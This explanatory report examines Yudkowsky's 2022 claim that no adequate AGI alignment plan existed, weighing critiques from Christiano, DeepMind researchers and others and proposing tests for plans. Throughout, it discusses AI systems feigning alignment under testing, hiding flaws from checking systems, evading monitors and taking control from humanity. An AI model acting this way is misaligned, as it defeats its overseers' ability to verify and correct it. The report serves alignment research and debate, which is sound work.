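# The claim that no adequate plan for aligning AGI existed in 2022

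## The charge of June 2022 and what it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. No such system existed in 2022, but several companies were trying to build one, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's sister company DeepMind, and all three had said publicly that the attempt might endanger humanity. Alignment is the field that works on this danger by trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems have become more capable than those people. By 2022 the field had plenty of research agendas, or lists of problems worth working on, but a plan is more demanding because it must state a route from the present to an AGI that people can operate safely.

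Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) lists 43 reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before the AI companies did. Item 42 begins "There's no plan." He writes that a surviving world would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, whereas in ours every candidate plan fails as soon as he points at its "giant visible gaping holes". Item 43 describes how people in a surviving world would behave. Those in charge would look for flaws in their own plans instead of proposing solutions and leaving others to refute them. If somebody raised a problem that might prove lethal later, they would answer with a solution or a reason it should not arise. Instead, he says, he saw an "uncomfortable shrug" and advice to wait for experimental evidence.

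### Three claims in two items

The wording runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. No organisation had written a plan down.
2. No plan that existed on paper survived obvious objections.
3. Organisations did not look for flaws in their own plans.

Taken literally, "There's no plan" is also hard to reconcile with the sentence about holes, since only an existing plan can have holes. The charitable reading, and the one worth answering, is that no adequate plan existed.

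The easiest of these questions to check is whether anybody had written down a plan, and the answer changed in August 2022, when OpenAI published its approach to alignment research. In December, Rob Bensinger (2022) reported in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that his MIRI colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan but strongly approved of its having one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals there had plans, or pieces of plans, on which the organisation had not agreed. Bensinger had not shown the draft to the companies and warned that it might be mistaken, so this is only testimony from outside.

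MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment either, as a staff member said when a reader asked for one in the comments on Bensinger's post. The staff member explained that MIRI had put everything into its research directions of 2017 to 2020, had concluded in late 2020 that they were moving too slowly, and was now supporting any idea with a "tiny scrap of hope". The same person pointed out that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI. This affects who is at fault, but it makes no difference to item 42, which is a complaint about the whole world.

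Bensinger argued that a plan should be written down because writing it makes a project's leaders state their main assumptions in one place, where they can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has undermined one. He did not expect events to follow the plan, and he accepted that a company might keep sensitive details vague.

The claim that every existing plan failed at once is harder to judge, because the test in item 42 depends on Yudkowsky's own judgment, and nobody else can apply it without first knowing what he was looking for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, doubted in a reply that same month that the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted was needed at all. In August eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the whole list, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records item 42 among those they rejected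 most firmly. Their reason was that a world could survive without the sort of plan they took him to mean, which does not dispute his report that no such plan existed.

The same eight people disagreed about item 43. Their exercise is some evidence against the claim that organisations never looked for flaws. Employees of an AGI company were working through a hostile list point by point and noting what it implied for their research, such as doing more to monitor what models can do. But they said that they spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind, and the charge concerns organisations. Outsiders can only partly see how hard a company's leaders look for weak points in its strategy.

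### What a plan had to deal with

Most of the list explains why Yudkowsky thought alignment was hard. Six difficulties come up often when he or others criticize a plan.

Engineers ordinarily learn by failing, but nobody would be left to correct the design after a failure on the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Yudkowsky's examples include a system that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients. He grants that weaker systems can teach researchers a lot beforehand. Most of the DeepMind researchers who commented on this point mostly agreed with it, though one observed that it is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction. Even if it is a truism, a plan still has to account for it. The open question is how much of what people learn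 before the first critical try will still be true after it.

Developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it. They have to train it where mistakes are harmless, and its good behaviour must then carry over to settings where mistakes are dangerous. A difference between the conditions of training and those of later use is called a distributional shift. Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that, because developers cannot show an AI real cases of its killing people, they must train it on flawed stand-ins. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that can see that it really could overpower its operators. No weaker system was ever in that position, and a laboratory imitation of it may teach the AI the wrong behaviour.

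The DeepMind group was less worried by this. One member asked why anyone should count on behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions when developers could train for what they want under those conditions. Others proposed producing the problems early, in weak systems, and studying them there. Yudkowsky had considered early demonstrations and thought they would help only if researchers foresaw every important problem, reproduced each in the right form, and found remedies that still worked later. Much depends on how gradually capability grows. Each new system is only somewhat unlike the last if growth is gradual, but many safeguards may fail together if capability jumps, as in what Soares calls the sharp left turn.

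Even flawless training signals might not produce the intended goals. In inner misalignment, a trained system ends up with goals other than the one its training rewarded. The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet it produced creatures who want food, company and sex, and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. Yudkowsky calls this the only known case of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. That makes it important, but it is a single case, and evolution differs from machine learning in many ways. He expects readers to raise those differences and thinks they give them too much weight. This item was among the most widely accepted at DeepMind, but one researcher thought the strong version "more false than not", because training towards a goal generally pushes a system's inner workings in that direction.

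Deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system behaves well because it expects its developers to check or modify it, makes the problem worse. An embezzler who leaves the accounts alone during an audit gives the auditors the same evidence as an honest clerk. If an AI understands its situation well enough, good conduct under test shows only that it knows what the testers want. Yudkowsky concludes that behaviour cannot reliably settle any fact the AI might want to hide. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed, but added that tools for looking inside a model would free developers from depending on behaviour alone.

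Developers also depend on human raters, who make systematic mistakes. If raters reward code that looks correct but can't follow every line of it, a model is rewarded as much for code with a well-hidden bug as for correct code, and more if the buggy code looks tidier. Yudkowsky argued that a model that learns perfectly from human ratings therefore learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. A very capable system could get the highest ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters.

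The last difficulty is that other developers arrive soon after. Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. A harmless AI is therefore not a solution by itself. His example was a sponge, which is safe but does not stop Facebook's AI lab from building something lethal six months later. He therefore thought the leader must use its AGI for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI systems. He meant this as a rough measure of the power required, not as a proposal.

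The DeepMind researchers agreed that the period of acute danger has to end, but objected strongly to the idea that a few people would end it with a single act. Some of them hoped for cooperation between Western laboratories, or for narrower AI that helps people agree on restrictions. How much a plan must achieve depends heavily on who is right. If governments and companies can restrain other developers, a developer can make do with a weaker and safer system.

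### The methods that plans relied on

Three families of methods appear in nearly every plan. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. RLHF makes models more useful, but it has an obvious weakness when the people judging are easy to fool.

Scalable oversight is meant to fix that weakness. The term covers methods for judging AI work that unaided humans cannot judge reliably, usually with help from other AI systems. For example, one model might point out faults in another's code, and a person would decide whether the faults are real. One of the DeepMind researchers described the hope as an overseer that is smarter than the model and so makes no mistakes that the model can easily exploit. Yudkowsky doubted that sufficiently capable AIs would check each other honestly, because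 a system that designs a machine could hide something in it that would later share the gains with the system that checks the design. He also denied that any output could be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to end the danger. One DeepMind respondent disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and much of the later argument over plans is about whether that is true.

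Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model from its internal computations instead of its behaviour. If it worked well enough, developers could check for deception by looking for the hidden goal itself. In 2022 it was far from working that well, as one of the more sympathetic readers at DeepMind conceded. Yudkowsky had two further objections. The first was that discovering that a moderately capable system is planning murder does not tell anyone how to build a strong system that isn't. The second was that training a model until the detector finds no more bad thoughts may remove those thoughts, or may only teach the model to think them in ways the detector misses. Several of the DeepMind researchers accepted the first point but thought he underestimated the effect of such a discovery. They thought proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would change the attitude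 of the whole industry.

### How much he asked for

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal act with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proofs, a perfect match with human values, or certainty that nobody will die. He thought nearly all of the difficulty lay in getting the risk of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that a little more effort would then probably bring it under five percent. His standard is stricter than the fifty percent figure suggests, because it applies only to a system powerful enough for a pivotal act and he wants justified grounds for believing the odds. Still, a critic cannot cite him to dismiss a plan merely because it might fail.

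He treats alignment as possible in principle. If a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, he writes, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives an example from neural networks. For decades researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals poorly through many layers, before they adopted the much simpler ReLU, which returns a number if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a century and unlimited retries, he would expect people to find similarly simple ideas for alignment. But he thought they could not find them before other developers catch up and also get alignment right on the first critical try.

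## What an adequate plan would have to contain

Checking Yudkowsky's verdict on a plan requires criteria that do not depend on his own ability to find flaws. Several authors have proposed some, either for judging a training method, the organisation that does the training, the written plan, or one finished system. A complete plan involves all of these, so their criteria mostly supplement each other.

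### The training method

Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI when he wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which compares eleven ways of building advanced AI with machine learning. He put four questions to each:

- Outer alignment: if the model really pursued the objective that developers train it on, would we like the result?
- Inner alignment: will the training actually produce a model that pursues that objective?
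- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a model this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished model be good enough at the work people want AGI to do?

Hubinger included the last two for safety rather than commercial reasons. Doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but he rejects it because it wouldn't change what anyone else does. An aligned system has to reduce the danger, for instance by helping with alignment research or giving its owners a lead they can use to make the world safer.

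The first of his eleven proposals shows how the questions apply. Developers train a model by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, then inspect it with transparency tools before release. On outer alignment, Hubinger thought it hard to predict what such an environment would reward in the long run. A model might follow instructions only to get more resources, or learn to cooperate with other AIs but not with us. On inner alignment, he thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a crude stand-in for the intended goal, but probably not a deceptive model trying to fool the inspectors. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had compared this kind of inspection to a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot, because developers who find a fault can discard the model and start again.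 Inspection gives them no second chance if a deceptive model passes it. Hubinger also worried that training in complicated environments might be much more expensive than training on text.

He later reorganised the four questions around what he called a training story. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) divides this into two parts. The training goal describes what the developers want the model to be doing internally, and the training rationale is their account of how and why training will produce such a model. In the paper's example, the goal is a model that only predicts data, such as the next words of a text. The rationale is that training on large amounts of text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that interpretability may be able to fill the remaining gap. Outer alignment and performance competitiveness are then questions about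 the goal, and the other two are questions about the rationale.

A developer writing a training story can't give good behaviour as the goal. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, written in 2022 by a participant in a training programme for new alignment researchers, re-examines the reinforcement learning proposal and finds its goal underspecified. People had argued loosely that an AI trained among cooperators would cooperate, but nobody had described an internal process that would keep it cooperative. The participant admits to inexperience and a shallow understanding of the proposals, but the gap is easy to see once somebody asks for the goal separately.

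### The organisation

A sound method does not help if the organisation skips steps or a thief copies the model. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what the project itself would need: trustworthy command, research closure (keeping dangerous results inside the project), strong operational security, a commitment to the common good, an alignment mindset, and sufficient resources. Yudkowsky wrote it in 2017, and MIRI published it nearly unedited on 30 May 2022, just before *AGI Ruin*. MIRI said in 2017 that it knew of no project that met all its conditions, though it saw ways one might.

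In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger quoted a summary of MIRI's strategy, also from 2017, that adds two demands. The project needs a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers must also be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their account of why the system is aligned. MIRI compared this to secure software, where a professional can explain simply why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Few people could give such an explanation for a large neural network.

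Outsiders have trouble applying Yudkowsky's dimensions. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a November 2023 catalogue of research, includes a line for them in its entries, and in at least one entry that line contains only a question mark.

### The written plan and the evidence for it

The December 2022 challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind concerned written plans. Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that a company might expect to answer some questions later, as long as it wrote down what it would do under each possible answer. Soares thought that disagreement inside a company was a reason to pick a plan early and record the points in dispute. The three considered it too vague for a company to plan to work out how to build AGI and then trust itself to be conscientious with it. A reader replied that a company should also publish predictions that could prove its assumptions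 false, and set up a system that forces it to change course when they do.

Safety cases apply a similar discipline to a particular system. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them to argue, with evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting, where "unlikely" means that the estimated probability over a fixed period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

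The developers first define what they want to deploy and where. They list the outcomes they must rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and justify their assumptions about the setting. Then they divide the deployment into parts, estimate the chance that each part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and consider what the parts could do together.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, and illustrate each with a reason a diamond might be safe from a robber. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who could not steal the diamond in any setting. In a control argument, he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he does not steal even when he could. In a deference argument, the head of a reliable security service vouches for the diamond's safety, with another AI system in the role of the security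 service. They expect developers to rely on these arguments in that order as systems become more powerful.

They also rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would apply to very capable systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. Tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, are practical and can be strong evidence, but they cannot support an inability argument about a system that has those capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that there were not yet well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument, and that the stakes will probably be higher by the time developers need them.

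Safety cases have a known weakness: the people who write them want approval. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case and have outside experts write a risk case against the system. Evaluators would read the two together before deciding. This addresses the complaint in item 43 more directly than any other proposal here, because it makes someone responsible for finding the flaws. Clymer and colleagues would also have auditors keep monitoring the system after deployment and withdraw approval as soon as new evidence undermined the safety case.

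The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since drafted templates for some of the arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers adopted the name and the basic idea but departed far from established practice. In older industries, people use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, but the alignment versions rarely or insufficiently allow for this. The same criticism applies to any plan that stops at release.

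### Six tests

The following tests are the report's own synthesis of these criteria, and none of the authors proposed them as a set.

1. Has the organisation written the plan down and made it public?
2. Do its authors state what they are aiming for and what must be true for the plan to work?
3. Do they answer each of the main difficulties?
4. Do they say how they would notice failure, and what they would do next?
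5. Can the organisation carry the plan out under competition, and does the plan account for other developers?
6. Is the organisation able to follow the plan, and bound to do so?

A plan passes a test only if the answer to every part of its question is yes. The main difficulties in the third test are the six from the previous section: the first critical try, distributional shift, inner misalignment, deceptive alignment, raters who make mistakes, and other developers who reach AGI soon after the first. A plan can answer a difficulty by solving it or by giving a good reason to think it will not arise. Judges will disagree most about this test, because whether a reason is good depends on questions about AI that were still unsettled in 2022. Passing every test would not prove that a plan works.

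Yudkowsky would make the fifth test stricter. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he says that a handful of coordinated projects could not stop someone else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later, and that even a few major governments could not unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He therefore requires a pivotal act. The MIRI staff member who answered questions under Bensinger's post recommended that leading companies aim for whichever sufficient act is easiest to align an AI for, which is probably the one that needs the least intelligence. Another commenter replied that even if humanity might need a pivotal act, recommending one to these companies could be bad advice, because such an act takes very good judgment and their researchers had shown poor judgment by racing ahead.

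Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act in his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thought aligned AI systems could lower the risk through many ordinary contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the danger, without any single decisive act. He also thought that searching for one gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do. Under the fifth test, a company may rely on a pivotal act, a treaty, an agreement within the industry or gradual improvement, but it has to say which and explain why it would be enough.

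The sources also differ over how public and how precise a plan must be. Yudkowsky wants a public plan from a project that keeps its research closed, which is consistent only if people can judge the plan without seeing the secret parts. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, whose author spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, says that people who have begun working towards engineering-style specifications for AGI are wasting their time. The second test therefore requires a stated aim and stated assumptions, but not a specification.

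### A toy plan

Consider the plan "use RLHF until the model behaves well". It is a caricature, but it's short enough to examine completely.

A company that publishes the sentence passes the first test. This shows how little that test demands.

It fails the second requirement. "Behaves well" describes conduct, and the company has not said what the model should do internally or which situations the good conduct should cover. The plan also doesn't state its assumptions, though a reader can supply them. It assumes that the raters can recognise good behaviour and that the model will learn the intended goal, not a stand-in for it. It also assumes that the model's good behaviour is not a pretence and will continue under conditions the company could not safely test, and that the company will finish before another developer causes a catastrophe.

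These assumptions concern exactly the main difficulties, so the plan also fails the third test. One of those difficulties is distributional shift. Testers usually put less effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) than all its users together will. Even without hostile users, testing can miss rare failures that then occur in use. If a model does something catastrophic on one request in a million, raters who check ten thousand typical responses have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. If users then send a hundred million similar requests, it will happen about a hundred times.

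On the fourth test, the company has a rule for when to stop training, but a model that is only pretending to be honest satisfies it as well as an honest one. If raters catch a model misbehaving, the company's only response is more RLHF, which might fix the fault or teach the model to hide it. The company has no instructions for what to do if a model never behaves well, or if it behaves badly after release. Adding an inspection with transparency tools would make the plan similar to the first proposal that Hubinger assessed, and his doubt about catching deceptive models would apply to it too.

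The plan fails the fifth test because it leaves out what other developers will do. The company itself could probably use RLHF and keep its lead, since RLHF costs little compared with training a large model from scratch and customers like the results. The plan also fails the sixth test, because nobody in the company has the job of deciding whether the model behaves well, and nothing prevents an impatient executive from deciding that it does.

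The company could fix some of this in an afternoon by writing down what it wants the model to be doing internally, where the good conduct should hold, and the five assumptions. It could also write down what evidence would count against each assumption and name the person who can stop a release. The plan would then pass the second test and partly pass the fourth and sixth, but writing this down would not help raters notice bugs they can't see.

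### Adding up the assumptions

Writing the assumptions down also lets people estimate the plan's overall chances. Suppose each of the toy plan's five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The plan needs all five to be true, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though each assumption looks fairly safe on its own. For a 90% chance overall, each assumption would need about a 98% chance of being true.

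The probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed. If raters are good at spotting bad behaviour, the model is more likely to learn the right goal, so the estimate for that second step should be higher than if we knew nothing about the raters. People who forget this can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps.

Fallbacks change the sum. Suppose that the company has a second method for each step, which it can use if the first one fails.

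| Fallback for each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 33% |
| Works in half the cases where the first method fails | 90% | 59% |
| Works in 80% of those cases | 96% | 82% |
| Always fails together with the first method | 80% | 33% |

The last row shows the problem to watch for in a real plan. A second team of raters adds almost nothing as a fallback if it misses the same well-hidden bugs as the first. A fallback also works only if somebody notices the first failure in time, which is the reason for the fourth test.

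Clymer and colleagues give an example with two routes to safety, either of which would be enough. Roughly, they suggest that an AI system is likely safe if it cannot replicate itself on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors its actions well enough. If the first condition has a 60% chance of being true and the other two have a 90% chance each, the second route works 81% of the time, and the chance that at least one route works is about 92%. This assumes that the routes are independent, which they probably are not, because a system capable enough to replicate itself is likely to be better than average at evading monitors and breaking security. If the chances of adequate security and monitoring drop to 80% and 60% when the system can replicate itself, the total falls to 79%.

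People also disagree about how likely a plan must be to succeed. Yudkowsky would have settled for less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The toy plan fails that test with a 33% chance of success and might pass with a 59% chance. The example threshold in Clymer and colleagues' framework is a 0.1% risk, five hundred times lower. However, Yudkowsky's threshold is for a single gamble that ends the danger, while theirs is for one deployment over a limited period. A company that accepted a 0.1% risk a hundred times would have run a total risk of nearly 10%.

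## Is it fair to demand a plan in advance?

Most technical fields progressed without the kind of advance plan Yudkowsky demands. Engineers build something, see how it fails, change it and build again, and few could have written down how they would succeed before they started. Yudkowsky does not dispute this, and in *AGI Ruin* he allows that a century of unlimited retries might be enough for alignment. But he treats alignment as an exception because if a failure on the first critical try kills everyone, nobody can build a second version. People would have to find the faults beforehand, and since they can't do so by running the dangerous system, they would have to do much of the work on paper.

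### One try or twenty

Suppose a serious attempt to align a dangerous AGI has a 10% chance of working. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one works is about 88%. The people are no more skilled when they have twenty attempts, but they survive their failures. With only one attempt, they could reach 88% only by making it nearly nine times as likely to work, and they would have to do that beforehand.

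The calculation assumes that each try has an independent 10% chance of success. Suppose instead that the general approach may be unsound, with even odds that every attempt has a 20% chance or that none has any chance. A single try would still succeed 10% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty tries would succeed falls to about 49%. Retries make up for bad luck, but they make up for a mistaken approach only if somebody recognises the mistake and changes course, which requires time and money as well as survivors.

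The calculation also treats the single try as if nothing came before it, which is its most disputed assumption. Developers will have built many weaker systems by then. Suppose the 10% is the chance that the design has no fault that weaker systems would reveal, multiplied by the chance that it has no fault that appears only in a system able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose too that testing on weaker systems removes every fault of the first kind and none of the second.

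| Chance of no fault that rehearsal would reveal | Chance of no fault that appears only at the critical try | Success without rehearsal | Success after rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Everyone in the table gets one critical try, and their chances of success range from 10% to 100%. Yudkowsky's arguments imply that the world is near the bottom of the table, where only foresight helps, while Christiano places it higher.

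### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) begins with nineteen major points of agreement. He thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He doubts that there will be a consensus about the danger before it is serious. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to the occasion, but he had become less confident since COVID. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in a matter of years, with a real chance that it takes only months.

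He concedes much of item 42 as well. He writes that no current plan had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification. In his description, the plan in 2022 was roughly to learn about alignment if it turned out to be a real problem, and to improve the approach along the way. If the problem is severe and emerges quickly, he would rather have a clearer plan further in advance. He thinks people would still have to adapt it, but would be much better off starting with something that "looks like it could work on paper".

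He even argues for the demand without assuming a sudden catastrophe. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. People will therefore have to rely on careful reasoning much more than usual for some of the most important questions.

Then he turns to the disagreements, most of which he states without argument. The first, which matters most here, is that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions that they could not yet answer, so they could work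 on alignment by trial and error. But nothing would force a company to finish this work before building AGI. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

The accusation is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who granted that weaker systems can teach researchers a lot. But his demand for a plan on paper depends both on there being only one try and on the premise that much of what people learn from weaker systems will stop being true when it matters. He argues for that premise separately, from distributional shift and sudden gains in capability.

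Christiano disputes that premise for several reasons. He expects AI to improve gradually, including at improving itself, and therefore expects systems that have either greatly advanced human research or killed people in more mundane ways to come before any that could overpower humanity with molecular machines. He doubts that an AI could hide its abilities and lie in wait, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He also sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require good behaviour to carry over in one big leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases.

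The point about hidden abilities is persuasive, but it does not extend to goals, which a system could hide even while showing everything it can do. Christiano agrees that, at some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would all perform well in training, because performing well preserves their influence. He answers that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that although they die if they fail to solve it, solving it would let them see and study the other problems.

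He also thinks Yudkowsky infers too much from human evolution. Animal breeding seems to him a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. If someone had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he finds it plausible that it would break down only far beyond present human abilities. He presents this conclusion as tentative, and it is hard to test.

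Other objections concern how anyone could know that every plan fails. Society had put very little effort into alignment by 2022, and Christiano thinks that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. So he does not consider MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) strong evidence that finding one is impossible. He also cites two of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considers wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two predictions are weak evidence about anyone's judgment, but it is fair to cite them in reply to a test that relies on one person's judgment.

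Christiano's more important point is that showing that the present version of a line of research fails does not show that every version will fail, whatever details future researchers choose. When Yudkowsky finds a hole in a plan, he shows that the plan is unfinished, but he needs a further argument to show that nobody can fill the hole. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky readily imagines a future AI finding some way to cause trouble, but is much less ready to imagine future humans finding some way to prevent it.

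Finally, Christiano says that there can be several hopes, any one of which might be enough. Like fallbacks, they raise the chance of success, but by less if they tend to fail together. His research focuses on cases where almost everything goes badly, but he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier cases.

### How much detail makes a plan

Christiano also wrote that he does not think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for. When a commenter found this implausible and asked what plan people did have, he replied that most worlds have no such plan, whether they survive or not. The best worlds, he wrote, would have many very good plans and extensive analysis of how each would play out, though this might not be the largest influence on decisions. He would give such a world a very low probability of doom even if alignment were impossible in principle,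 presumably because its people would notice and not build AGI.

The reader suggested that the existing plan was at least to fix the holes and not deploy powerful AGI until then. Christiano would not call that a plan. He said many people hoped for it and had thought somewhat about how to build enough agreement about the risk to delay deployment by six months to two years. He added that no existing plan was both likely enough to work and able to survive close examination. Christiano is Yudkowsky's most prominent critic, but his view here is close to the charitable reading of "There's no plan". They disagree about how much one can infer from the lack of a plan about the chance of survival. Christiano guesses that if alignment is hard, people will not follow any existing plan very closely, whether or not they succeed.

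Another commenter thought the argument was really about how detailed something must be to count as a plan. If the plan is to keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved, whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter doubted that detail helps as much as Yudkowsky believes, and gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose plan for solving flight worked even though it would not have met Yudkowsky's standard.

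A third commenter replied that Yudkowsky accepts that trial and error usually works very well, and does not claim that detailed plans are useful for solving problems in general. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky claims that trial and error will not work for aligning AGI, which leaves detailed plans as the only hope.

The Wright brothers needed little detail in advance because they could learn from each crash. They tested gliders for three seasons before they added an engine. Their powered machine stalled and hit the sand on its first attempt, on 14 December 1903, and they repaired it and flew three days later. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliding experiments they studied, was killed in a crash in 1896, but others continued from his results. An AI company that expects to learn in the same way has to show that its failures will come before the critical try and will resemble what could go wrong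 on it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a closer comparison, the Moon landing. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), he says the phrase had confused him, and he ties it to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. This makes the idea precise enough to argue about. In the simplest case, a single AI system could take over by itself, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no system is ever in that position. In other cases, several systems could take over together, which he thinks would be harder to avoid if companies deploy superhuman AI agents throughout the economy.

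Carlsmith also points out that the lack of a second chance is not alarming on its own. People drive to work even though they couldn't try again after a fatal crash, because they have good reason to expect to arrive. The argument for a plan therefore depends on separate reasons to think failure is reasonably likely, and he says there might well be such reasons in the case of AI.

Carlsmith notes that humans sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. They do this by first working in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones to make them suitably confident. NASA flew a crew around the Moon in 1968, and in May 1969 another crew took the lander down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. The landing in July was a first try only for the last part of the descent and what followed. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that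 developers cannot rehearse in this way. Unlike a lander, an AI that understands its situation might behave differently when it notices that the situation is real. But he agrees with Christiano that people can learn from failures short of extinction, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over.

### Whether the problems will show themselves

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses the same facts to advise people where to work. If people can see the problems with AI and fix them one by one, they will probably survive whatever anyone does now. The worlds where AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds where this process fails, and people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those. One of the most basic ways it can fail is that a problem stays hidden, so a team follows the usual procedure, tests, finds nothing and moves on with the fault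 still there.

This supports the demand for a plan, but it doesn't show that trial and error will fail, only that most of the value of advance planning lies in the worlds where it does. A commenter objected that iteration doesn't simply succeed or fail, because fields vary greatly in how quickly and clearly they get feedback. Researchers can also restate a problem that is hard to iterate on so that they can test proposed solutions against toy cases and counterexamples. The objection seems right, so a good plan would include ways to reveal hidden problems early.

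Some people expect the problems to show themselves without much help. The researcher Sam Marks commented under Christiano's post that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can deceive competently, which would give developers some chances to iterate. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes several such comments, including his. The expectation is reasonable, since clumsy deception usually comes before skilled deception. But how developers respond matters a great deal, because training away each lie they catch may only teach the system to hide the next one better.

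Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, made a broader case in an interview recorded in December 2025. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises him as expecting that "we'll see problems coming". On this account, there is some risk that AI systems will stop behaving well once they are able to take over, but researchers can already practise on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing superhuman systems and interpreting them. Shah said that AI development had proved fairly smooth, so people who know how much computing power and labour will go into the next systems have a decent sense of how capable they will be. His approach to alignment research is to look at what goes wrong now, forecast what will go wrong with the next few models, perhaps a year ahead, and fix it by fairly normal methods.

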